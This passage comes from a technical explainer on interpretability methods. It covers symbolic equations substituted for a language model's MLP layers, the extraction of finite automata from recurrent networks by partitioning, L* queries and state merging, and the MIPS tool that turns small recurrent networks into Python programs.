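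The formula for multiplication, ab + b/(1.66 − 31.3 sin a), shows why such terms should be interpreted cautiously. For most values of a, the extra term is negligible; at a = 500, it changes the answer by about a hundredth of one percent. But when a is 132, 223, 842 or 933, the denominator is almost zero and the term becomes huge. It seems unlikely that Llama computes the sine of a three-digit number in radians, since the sine repeats every 6.28 and has no connection with decimal digits. The search probably included the sine because it was a simple way to single out a few numbers on which Llama had made large errors. This could easily be checked by asking Llama to multiply 132 and 223 by new numbers.

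The formula for counting uses only the first four digits of the string. Llama may not use the last two, or the search may have failed. Changing only those two digits and checking whether the answer changes would show which explanation is right.

The distilled function here covers many runs of the network, along with any working it wrote down, so even a perfect formula would not describe a single run. Llama could write up to 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) before its answer, and separate software picked out the final number.

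### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues made their layer replacements in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. They replaced each layer's MLP, a block that processes each token's activations separately. In this model, an MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, to compress the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8, so that eight equations in 32 variables could replace each MLP.

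They ranked the layers by how much damage replacing each one did and started with the least damaging. The table gives the rise in perplexity over the original model's 10.79 for the equations and for two controls: compressing with the original MLP still running, and removing the MLP.

| MLPs replaced | Equations | Compression only | MLP removed | Gain in speed | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
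| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% | 473 MB (8.0%) |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 12.6% | 788 MB (13.4%) |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |

The speed and memory figures measure efficiency. In Tan and colleagues' measurements, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is faster than the versions with five or more replacements and has the same or lower perplexity, although they describe all seven versions as lying on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among similar models.

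When equations replace the MLPs in up to three layers, nearly all the damage comes from the compression. The equations' good fit is only limited encouragement for interpretability, because they have to reproduce only the small part of the MLP that survives compression. Compared with removing the MLPs, using the equations avoids only about a fifth of the damage when one layer is replaced, and about a third when seven are. Most of what these MLPs contribute is in directions that the compression discards, so the equations don't describe it. The remaining variables are also hard to interpret, because each is a weighted mixture of 1,536 activations, chosen for how much it varies rather than for what it means.

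With five or more layers replaced, the equations do better than the original MLPs with the same compression, so a surrogate can do well in a replacement test because it differs from the component in a helpful way. Perhaps simple formulas are less sensitive to inputs that earlier replacements have distorted. In the model's second layer, however, the equations did much worse than the original MLP. Compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression with equations raised it by almost 2,000.

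### Fitting one part at a time

Defenders of symbolic distillation can answer that much of this trouble comes from fitting too much of the network at once. If a researcher fits a separate equation to each component and tests it by substituting it for that component, the equations have to match how the network divides the computation among its components.

Cranmer and colleagues checked directly whether the messages in their graph networks, trained on particle simulations, were linear mixtures of the true forces. The R² was at least 0.947 for all eight systems in the bottleneck networks and never above 0.036 in the standard networks. This comparison doesn't use symbolic regression, so it is independent evidence that the formula extracted from a bottleneck network describes a quantity the network computes. But it requires knowing the true forces, and it benefits from an architecture that allows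 each message to depend on only two particles. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without such constraints may spread one function over several components, so that no single component contains anything worth distilling.

Working in small steps limits how far a surrogate's method can depart from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the analogy that two sorting algorithms are probably the same if they must have the same memory contents after every step. But he also gives an example in which the methods differ within a single step. The original network computes absolute values, using two simple units for each input. Its surrogate is a transcoder, a replacement layer trained to give the same output while keeping few of its units active at a time. When one repeated data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit, absent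 from the original network, that recognised this data point and produced the memorised answer.

Olah largely removed the memorising unit by also training the transcoder to match how the original's output responds to small changes in each input. He presents this as a preliminary result in a toy model. A distilled equation could be checked the same way, since its slopes are easy to calculate. This would catch some equations that match the network's outputs at the tested points but compute them differently.

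Replacing a larger part of a network leaves more room for the replacement to compute its outputs differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders that span several layers, in a small logical model whose workings are known. These transcoders can turn a chain of steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behaviour.

Equations that fit separate parts of a network must also work when joined together. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) therefore tests a description both by replacing one component at a time and by chaining the descriptions of successive components and comparing the result with the network's. For a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, one set of descriptions disagreed with the network on about 1.3% of samples in both tests, and a simpler set on about 0.3%.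 Such a result supports a claim about what each component passes to the next, so the explanation is only as detailed as the parts the researcher chose to replace.

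## How is a finite automaton extracted from a recurrent network?

Combining descriptions is hardest in a recurrent network, which applies the same component repeatedly. The network reads a string one symbol at a time, computing a new hidden state from the old one and the next symbol. After the last symbol, a classifier turns the final hidden state into "accept" or "reject". An equation for one step would have to stay accurate through hundreds of repetitions, and readers would still have to work out what the repeated steps achieve together.

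A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has only finitely many states. To accept the strings with an even number of a's, it needs two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state when it reads an a, stays in the same state when it reads a b, and accepts if it ends in Even. The strings that a machine accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The language of balanced parentheses is not regular, because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep and a finite automaton can only count up to a fixed depth.

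Researchers usually test extraction methods on seven regular languages that Tomita published in 1982. The number of states includes any dead state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance.

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10, repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s is followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
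| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | The numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 5 |

### Dividing up the hidden states

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata from small networks in four steps:

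1. Divide the range of each neuron, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts. With N neurons, this gives q^N cells.
2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each possible symbol, and note the cell in which the next hidden state falls. A new cell becomes a new state of the automaton, and a cell seen before closes a loop.
3. Repeat this from every new cell until no more appear.
4. Merge any states that no continuation can tell apart. This standard procedure, called minimisation, doesn't change the language.

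Different values of q can give different automata. Giles and colleagues tried several values on several networks and chose the smallest automaton that they extracted repeatedly. In one test, a program generated a random ten-state automaton, which the researchers did not look at, and used it to label 1,000 strings. Three of the four networks they trained on these strings learned them. The same ten-state automaton was extracted from two of those three networks, in one case for q = 2, 3 and 4, while the other automata were all different and usually very large. The researchers then looked at the automaton that had labeled the strings and found that it matched the ten-state automaton they had extracted.

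The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%, and the automaton misclassified none. Like some distilled equations, the automaton therefore describes the true rule more accurately than it describes the network it came from.

Equal division becomes impractical as networks grow. With q = 2 and 50 neurons, there are about a quadrillion cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried it on networks of this size and larger in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, and the extraction did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

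Clustering avoids the explosion in the number of regions by placing them only where hidden states occur. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used k-means, which sorts vectors into k groups around k centres. For each group and symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition. If k is too small, two hidden states with different successors can fall in the same group. The network then seems to move from that group to different groups on the same symbol, although it is deterministic. Keeping only the most frequent transition hides this conflict without resolving it.

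### Does the observer create the machine?

In the mid-1990s, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that methods of this kind can return a finite automaton even when the network is nothing like one. Two situations count as the same state of an automaton only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible continuation. Clustering groups hidden states that are close together, but these may later produce very different outputs. Kolen demonstrated this with a three-neuron network that outputs A or B depending on the sign of one neuron. A thousand starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01, gave a mixture of As and Bs by the seventh step. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region that the network can reach, and grouping states more finely would only have delayed this.

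Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is to the right of a line and l if it is to the left. This gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length, and wheels of different speeds give runs of different lengths. A machine that recognises all these sequences has to count, so no finite automaton can do it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the sequences require an even more powerful kind of machine. The wheels are the same in both cases, and Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines which machine a system is equivalent to.

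The wheel example is a weaker argument than it first appears. The need to count arises only when wheels of many speeds are pooled, since one wheel at one speed produces at most three kinds of run (or seven, with three regions). A trained network also has its own boundary between accept and reject, which the researcher doesn't choose. The argument about diverging hidden states is more serious, but it only matters for networks whose hidden states do diverge.

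Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mirror the smallest automaton for that computation. A textbook page, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, turns this into the condition that if the automaton goes from state i to state j on some symbol, the network must carry every point of region i into region j on that symbol. Points in the same region can move apart, but never into regions that stand for different states, so the automaton is not the observer's invention. Extraction by cells or clusters, however, checks only some of the points in each region.

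Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test for whether a network is a finite automaton. The test starts with two regions, accept and reject, and splits each one according to where its points go on the next symbol, until all the points in a region go to the same region on each symbol. If the network is not finite-state, the splitting should go on forever. Since a computer can only test a finite grid of points, they ran the test on a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid and compared the sizes of the resulting automata.

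They applied this to networks with two hidden neurons, trained on Tomita's small sets of strings. After the network for language 6 had learned its strings, the automaton had 7,123 states on the coarse grid and 39,200 on the fine one, which suggests that the network was not finite-state. With more training, both grids gave three states. The network for language 4 made the same change between one pass through its training data and the next, although its weights changed by only 0.004. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 did not make this change even after 10,000 passes, although they classified all their training strings correctly. So Kolen's worry was justified for some trained networks. The hidden states for language 5 looked like scattered points with no clusters, but the test still produced a seven-state automaton.

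In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) show what it takes for a network to keep its states apart. They program an automaton into a network with one neuron per state and weights of strength H. Apart from small influences from other neurons, a neuron with value x then has the value

1/(1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2))

at the next step. With H = 3, a neuron that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.57, 0.56 and 0.54, and ends up at 0.5, where it no longer carries any information. With H = 8, it goes to 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93, and settles near 0.98. The change happens at H = 4. Omlin and Giles programmed a random 100-state automaton into 101 neurons and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. For H above 6.3, the network made no errors. Trained networks, by contrast, often get worse on long strings because their states drift.

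Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, build clustering into training so that the network develops discrete states. This doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues answer Kolen with experiments on ordinary training. They trained networks on the Tomita languages from random initial hidden states and found that the choice of initial state hardly affected the extracted automata. Their result is reassuring about well-trained networks on simple languages, but it can't rule out the behaviour that Blair and Pollack found in networks trained on very few strings.

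### Learning from counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues take a different approach, based on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a teacher, which here is the trained network. In a membership query, the teacher receives a string and returns whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the teacher receives a complete automaton and either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

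L* keeps a table in which each row is a string, each column is a continuation, and each entry records whether the network accepts the row followed by the column. If two strings have identical rows, L* treats them as leading to the same state. Suppose that a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of a's. The first row and the only initial column are both the empty string, ε. The network accepts ε and b, and rejects a, so b leads back to the state of ε, but a needs a new state. L* then tries each symbol after a. The network accepts aa and rejects ab, so aa returns to the first state and ab stays in the second. After these five membership queries, every state has a transition for every symbol, and L* proposes an automaton with two states, Even and Odd.

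Suppose instead that the network has learned to reject only strings with exactly one a. All five answers are the same as before, so L* proposes the same automaton. But the network accepts aaa, which the automaton rejects. This counterexample shows that aa and ε can't lead to the same state, because adding an a to each gives different answers. L* therefore adds "then a" as a column.

| String | Then nothing | Then a |
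|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa | accept | accept |
| b | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | accept |
| aab | accept | accept |

The row for aa differs from those for ε and a, so aa becomes a third state. Each of the four rows below it matches one of these three. The new automaton has one state for no a's, one for a single a, and one for two or more, which is the rule this network follows.

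Finding aaa is hard because nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton by dividing the hidden states into regions, and run it in parallel with the one from L*. At first there is only one region, so it contains the hidden states after both ε and a, while L*'s automaton puts the two strings in different states. At least one of the automata must be wrong, and running the network shows which. The network accepts ε and rejects a, as L*'s automaton does, so the region is too large and the method splits it. If the network had contradicted L*'s automaton, the method would have returned the misclassified string as a counterexample.

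In the example, if the hidden state after aa has its own region, the search continues from there and reaches aaa. If it shares a region with ε, the search treats that region as already explored, never tries aaa, and accepts the wrong automaton. To make this less likely, the first split cuts the space along ten dimensions, creating up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds just one region, using a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw a boundary around the hidden state in question.

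This also answers much of Kolen's objection. L* separates states by their continuations, as Kolen's definition requires, and uses regions only to look for counterexamples. A badly chosen region can cause a counterexample to be missed, which may leave the extracted automaton too simple. But the automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires, because every counterexample is a string on which the two differ.

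### Errors in perfect networks

Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for each of the Tomita languages in under two seconds. Their networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs) with two layers of 100 hidden values each. They then trained nine GRUs on random ten-state automata over three letters and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. Six extractions ran out of time, in which case the method returns its latest automaton. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average, they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Across a larger set of 54 networks that included these nine, 36 extractions finished with exactly the target automaton. Another stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

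Extraction can reveal errors in networks that seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM, another common recurrent type, to recognise strings of letters in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order. It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the target automaton, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned the rule. Another 85 seconds of searching turned up aca11, which the network accepts even though it has no 2, 3, 4 or 5. When time ran out at 400 seconds, the extracted automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9% of the other strings sampled.

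Another LSTM correctly classified all 42,000 strings in a set of simple email addresses and near misses. The extraction method took 1.6 seconds to find that the network accepts 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one that the researchers had supplied at the start. But L* never produced a good description of the network. Its last automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

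For networks trained on balanced parentheses, which is not a regular language, each automaton that L* proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample increased the depth by one, up to eight. When random sampling replaced the search through regions, extraction reached a depth of only two or three. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, even though the GRU classifies all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

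### Merging prefixes

An automaton can also be extracted using a fixed set of strings, without equivalence queries. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) start with a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the strings in the set. They label each state with the network's decision on its prefix and record the network's hidden state after reading that prefix. Then they merge pairs of states with the same label and nearly the same hidden state.

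For the rule that a string must contain an even number of a's, two strings are enough, aab and ab. Their prefixes are ε, a, aa, aab and ab. If the network has learned the rule cleanly, the hidden states after ε, aa and aab are almost identical, and so are those after a and ab. Merging each group leaves two states, Even and Odd. The step from a to aa becomes a transition from Odd back to Even, and the steps from aa to aab and from a to ab become loops. The merged automaton handles strings of any length, whereas the tree of prefixes could only recognise the strings used to build it.

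"Nearly the same" means that the cosine of the angle between two hidden states is above 0.99. In a fully saturated network, each of the 100 hidden values is either −1 or 1, so this threshold separates even two states that differ in a single value, which have a cosine of 0.98. A threshold that is too low merges different states. On language 2, a threshold of 0.5 produced an automaton that accepts only the empty string. A threshold that is higher than necessary only leaves duplicate states, which minimisation removes.

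With 300 strings, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the right automaton for languages 1 to 6 in every run, and for language 7 in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. K-means did equally well on the first six languages but got only 57% on language 7. These were simple recurrent networks. An LSTM can count, so for some tasks a finite automaton can only approximate it, and Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting an automaton with a counter instead.

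They also found that training continues to change a network after its accuracy has stopped improving. All their networks reached 100% accuracy on separate test strings within one or two passes through the data. For language 6, a network was equally accurate after 2 passes and after 20, but the later version yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging, before minimisation, tended to fall during training, with some sudden increases. The network apparently begins with several versions of the same state and gradually compresses them into one.

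Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively suggest that growing weights cause this. Larger weights push the hidden values towards −1 and 1, and in the limit of infinitely large weights such a network is a finite automaton. This explanation fits Omlin and Giles' programmed neurons, which hold their values only when H is large enough. The explanation also implies that two networks with the same perfect score can differ in how well an automaton describes them.

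### What the states correspond to inside the network

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for known automata inside recurrent networks. They trained about 500 networks, each on its own random regular language, and tried to read the current state of that language's smallest automaton from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. But merging a few of the automaton's states into "superstates" raised accuracy, and by more than merging states at random did.

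Casey's theorem, by which a network has to mirror every state of the smallest automaton, applies to networks that carry out the computation correctly. Michalenko and colleagues required only a certain level of accuracy, so their result need not conflict with it. A network can confuse two states and lose little accuracy if few strings depend on the difference. An automaton written from knowledge of the task may therefore distinguish states that the network does not.

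An interchange intervention on the whole hidden state gives no new evidence, because it copies everything relevant from the source. The result is the network's output for the source prefix followed by the rest of the base string, which an ordinary membership query would also give. So any automaton that classifies all strings as the network does will pass this test.

Swapping only part of the hidden state tests how a network stores the automaton's states. The four states for language 5 combine two facts: whether the number of 0s is even and whether the number of 1s is even. A network might store each fact along its own direction, or it might store the four combinations as four unrelated points. The extracted automaton is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to treat the two facts as separate variables and swap one at a time.

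### Probabilities and the limits of comparison

Recurrent language models output probabilities, so researchers extract weighted automata from them. Each transition in a weighted automaton has a number. The weight of a path is the product of its transition numbers, a starting number and a stopping number, and the weight of a string is the sum over all paths that spell it. A simple example has one state and one symbol, a. It reads another a with probability ½ and stops with probability ½, so a string of n a's has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, mention several extraction methods, including an extension of L* by Weiss and colleagues that answers equivalence queries by sampling.

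Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network and every weighted automaton, whether the two are equivalent. The proof assumes that the network uses rectified linear units, a common type of neuron, and has unlimited numerical precision. Such a network can run any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. It can be built so that the weights it assigns to strings match those of the one-state automaton while the program runs and differ once it halts. The network and the automaton are then equivalent exactly if the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. Nor can any algorithm compute a distance between them in every case, since a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

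Comparing the network and the automaton only on strings up to a given length is possible in principle, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially. When both define proper probability distributions, one can determine whether any string's probability differs between them by more than some threshold c. One lists strings until their total probability is at least 1 − c under both the network and the automaton. No remaining string's probability can then differ by more than c. But with a limit on string length, this problem is NP-hard even for networks that store each number in two bits, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for every network.

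These results rule out a general tool that takes any network and any automaton and certifies that they match. Researchers can still find counterexamples, each of which takes a single run to check, or prove a match for a particular network, as Omlin and Giles did for the ones they constructed. The undecidability also depends on unlimited precision. A real network has finitely many hidden states, but if each state consists of 100 32-bit values, there could be 2³²⁰⁰ of them, far too many to check.

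### Larger alphabets and transformers

On small alphabets, both L* and state merging can recover correct automata from well-trained recurrent networks. The experiments above used between 2 and 38 symbols, and Merrill and Tsilivis name larger alphabets and automata as the next problem. L* must test every symbol in every state, so an automaton with 100 states and a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require five million membership queries for each column of the table.

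Transformers present a further difficulty because they have no fixed-size hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. At each position, a transformer can use its activations from all earlier positions. Membership queries still work, since they require only a decision on a string. The region-based search for counterexamples does not carry over directly, because it computes each new hidden state from the previous one and a single symbol. Random sampling can still be used, but it missed most of the errors in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues.

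State merging requires only a decision and a vector for each prefix, and a transformer that reads from left to right can supply both. But the vector at the last position is only part of what the transformer uses to process later symbols. Two prefixes may have almost the same vector at that position and still lead to different answers after the same continuation, so each merge would need a check on further strings.

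## How is executable code extracted from a recurrent network?

A finite automaton needs a separate state for each value the network might have to store, so it can be unreadable even when the underlying rule is simple. Suppose a network reads ten numbers between 0 and 99 and outputs their running total. The automaton needs a state for every total from 0 to 990, and most of these states need a transition for each of the 100 possible inputs. A program needs only one variable for the total and one rule that adds the next number to it. When the program applies this rule in a loop, it can handle lists of any length and totals that never occurred in the data, which a table of observed states doesn't cover.

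On those new inputs, however, the program may differ from the network. For example, the network might multiply the old total by 0.9999 before adding the next number. If all ten numbers are 99, the network's total is 989.55, which rounds to the correct 990. After a hundred 99s, its total is about 49 too low, while a program that simply adds still gives the correct sum and so doesn't match the network.

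*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. At each step, a function f updates the network's hidden state, and a function g computes an output from it. MIPS trains a network, simplifies its weights, translates its hidden states into bits or integers, and then searches for short formulas for f and g. A template supplies the loop that runs these formulas.

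### Finding a small network

Five numbers describe the size of such a network: the number of hidden values, and the width and depth of f and of g. Michaud and colleagues allowed about 75 million combinations and ranked them in strict order of priority, preferring first a shallow g, then a shallow f, then few hidden values, and finally narrow layers.

At each size it tries, MIPS trains five networks from different random weights. If none gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples, MIPS tries a larger size. After the first success, it searches back down for a smaller network that also works.

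A single hidden value was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, while the largest network needed 81. When the task was to output the number that came k steps earlier, the smallest network had k + 1 hidden values, just enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

### Rewriting the weights

Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If f is linear, it has the form

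new h = Wh + Vx + b,

where h is the hidden state, x the input, W and V matrices of weights, and b a constant vector. Now multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A. If W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab, and g first undoes the multiplication by A, all the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a simple standard form, in five steps that Michaud and colleagues call normalisers:

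1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. This only makes the next step numerically safer.
2. The Jordan normal form makes W as nearly diagonal as possible, so that the hidden values influence one another as little as they can. In a network that remembers recent numbers, what remains is a chain in which each value moves one place along at every step. Learned weights never form a perfect chain, so MIPS tolerates quite large deviations when it looks for one.
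3. The Toeplitz step uses transformations that leave W unchanged to simplify V, so that the input enters in as few places as possible.
4. De-biasing removes constants that have no effect on later hidden states and corrects g to compensate.
5. Quantisation rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of an integer.

The first four steps preserve the network's behaviour, apart from numerical error, but rounding can change that behaviour. In the example above, rounding would turn 0.9999 into 1 and remove the error that builds up on long lists.

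Michaud and colleagues show the effect of the normalisers by running MIPS with and without them on a network that sums the last five numbers. In both extracted programs, the update rules use the old values of the variables a to e, and the output uses the new ones.

| | Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|---|
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
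| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The program on the right stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The program on the left gives the same answers, though it looks like a different algorithm. Both output 0 when the input is all zeros, and both output 1 five times and then return to 0 when the input is a single 1 followed by zeros. Because the rules are linear apart from their constants, these two cases are enough to show that the programs agree on every list.

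The two versions describe the network equally accurately and make equivalent predictions, and the normalisers select the more readable one. Each variable in either program corresponds to a direction in the network's hidden space, so a researcher who records A can test both programs with interchange interventions on the original weights.

### Bits and grids

Hidden states are still lists of decimal numbers, and MIPS has to find out which discrete values they stand for. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, but the clusters don't show which one stands for 00, 01, 10 or 11. MIPS therefore tries all 24 ways of labelling them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible labellings grows to 40,320 with eight clusters and about 21 trillion with sixteen.

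When a network stores integers, its hidden states tend to lie on a regular grid, which is usually slanted and has gaps where a combination of integers never occurred. Suppose a network with one hidden value produces 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences between these points are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and the grid spacing is the largest number that divides them all, 1.5. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 turns the hidden values into 1, 2, 4 and 5, with 3 missing presumably because it never came up.

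The usual way to find a greatest common divisor is to divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. Noise can make the result far too small. If two differences that should be 1.5 and 3 come out as 1.49 and 3.01, the successive remainders are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The resulting grid spacing is 0.01, which is so fine that almost any set of points would fit. MIPS therefore stops when the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries many thresholds and keeps the grid with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the integers plus the number needed to correct the remaining errors. For grids in several dimensions, it applies the same kind of division to the areas or volumes that the points span.

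If f is linear, MIPS can read the grid directly from the weights. For example, in a network that sums the last two numbers, V gives the direction in which the newest number moves the hidden state, and WV gives the direction for the number before it. W²V is nearly zero because older numbers don't affect the sum.

A grid doesn't determine where the counting starts or in which direction it runs. This explains some of the odder programs MIPS produced. For example, its program for a running total starts at 884 (probably the largest total in the sample), subtracts each new number, and outputs 884 minus the result.

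### The extracted adder

Once every hidden state is translated into bits or integers, f and g become tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it lists all the cases in which the output is 1. If the output depends only on how many bits are 1, it also writes a formula based on that count and keeps the shorter of the two. For integers, it first tries linear regression with rounded coefficients. If the table isn't linear, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from ten operations, which include absolute value and remainder but not minimum or maximum.

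The program for binary addition has two variables, a and b. At each step it reads one digit from each number, c and d, starting with the lowest digits. The new a is 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1. The new b is 1 if at least two of them are. The program then outputs a. This is how children learn to add on paper, with b as the carry. To add 3 and 1, it reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0:

| Step | Digits read | Old carry | Output | New carry |
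|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4 with the lowest digit first.

MIPS fits the network's transitions from one hidden state to the next, so this program is better evidence about the network than a program fitted only to the network's answers. But Michaud and colleagues judged programs by their accuracy on the task and did not intervene on the network. An interchange intervention could test whether the network stores the carry separately. For example, the base could be 3 + 1 and the source 1 + 0. After the first step, the source has an output bit of 1 and a carry of 0. If a researcher replaces the base's value with the source's only along the direction that supposedly holds the carry, the program predicts the output 0, 1, 0. If the first digit also changes to 1, that direction holds more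 than the carry.

This swap is possible because the four clusters form a parallelogram, which gives each bit its own direction. Michaud and colleagues found clusters in more irregular positions in some other networks. The direction that changes one bit might then depend on the values of the other bits, in which case a linear alignment map would not fit.

Michaud and colleagues also translated the adder by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the resulting program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. The proof does not extend to the network, but one could check the network by running it on all of the roughly one million pairs.

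The program extracted for a simpler task, outputting 1 when both input digits are 1, has two variables, although one would be enough. The update rule for one of them lists six separate cases, which show that the program stores some information about the previous pair of digits, although this never affects its output. Most likely the previous pair still shifts the network's hidden state a little, and MIPS labelled the shifted states separately. Minimisation, the last step in extracting an automaton, would have merged these states and hidden this detail of the network.

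### The benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into a new list. MIPS solved 32 of them, meaning it produced a program with perfect accuracy. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model, which solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not.

The benchmark excludes every task on which training failed to reach 100% accuracy, so the 52% success rate measures extraction alone. Michaud and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, and many are similar. Eleven of the 32 successes are variants of two tasks, summing the last few numbers and recalling a number from a few steps back.

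The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box*, lists the kind of formula search that each task requires, and the success rates differ greatly:

| Search required | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Formulas for bits | 15 | 10 |
| Trying all short formulas | 27 | 5 |
| Beyond what MIPS can express | 2 | 0 |

So MIPS is reliable when the network's computation is linear, and rarely succeeds when it has to search for a nonlinear formula on integers.

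The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo dates from January 2024, and language models have since become far better at programming. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo was given one pair of ten-number lists per attempt and had three attempts, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples each. Luck seems to have played a part too, since GPT-4 Turbo found the rule for summing the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the last two or three.

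Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) later found in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* that, on other tasks, specialised search tools matched or beat GPT-5 in four areas of program synthesis, though newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. Such comparisons matter little for explaining networks. GPT-4 Turbo never had access to the networks, so even its correct programs describe only the task.

### Noisy grids and continuous quantities

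Michaud and colleagues trace the failures to two main causes. In the first, the hidden states are close to a grid, but noise or curvature moves some of them too far. On the grid above, with spacing 1.5 and offset 0.2, the integer 4 belongs at 6.2. If the network produces 5.4 instead, the nearest grid point is the one for 3, and the table gets a wrong entry. This kind of error happened with a network that subtracts the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person could ignore a few bad entries and guess the rule, but MIPS requires a formula that fits every point it checks, so it finds nothing. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a smaller range of numbers.

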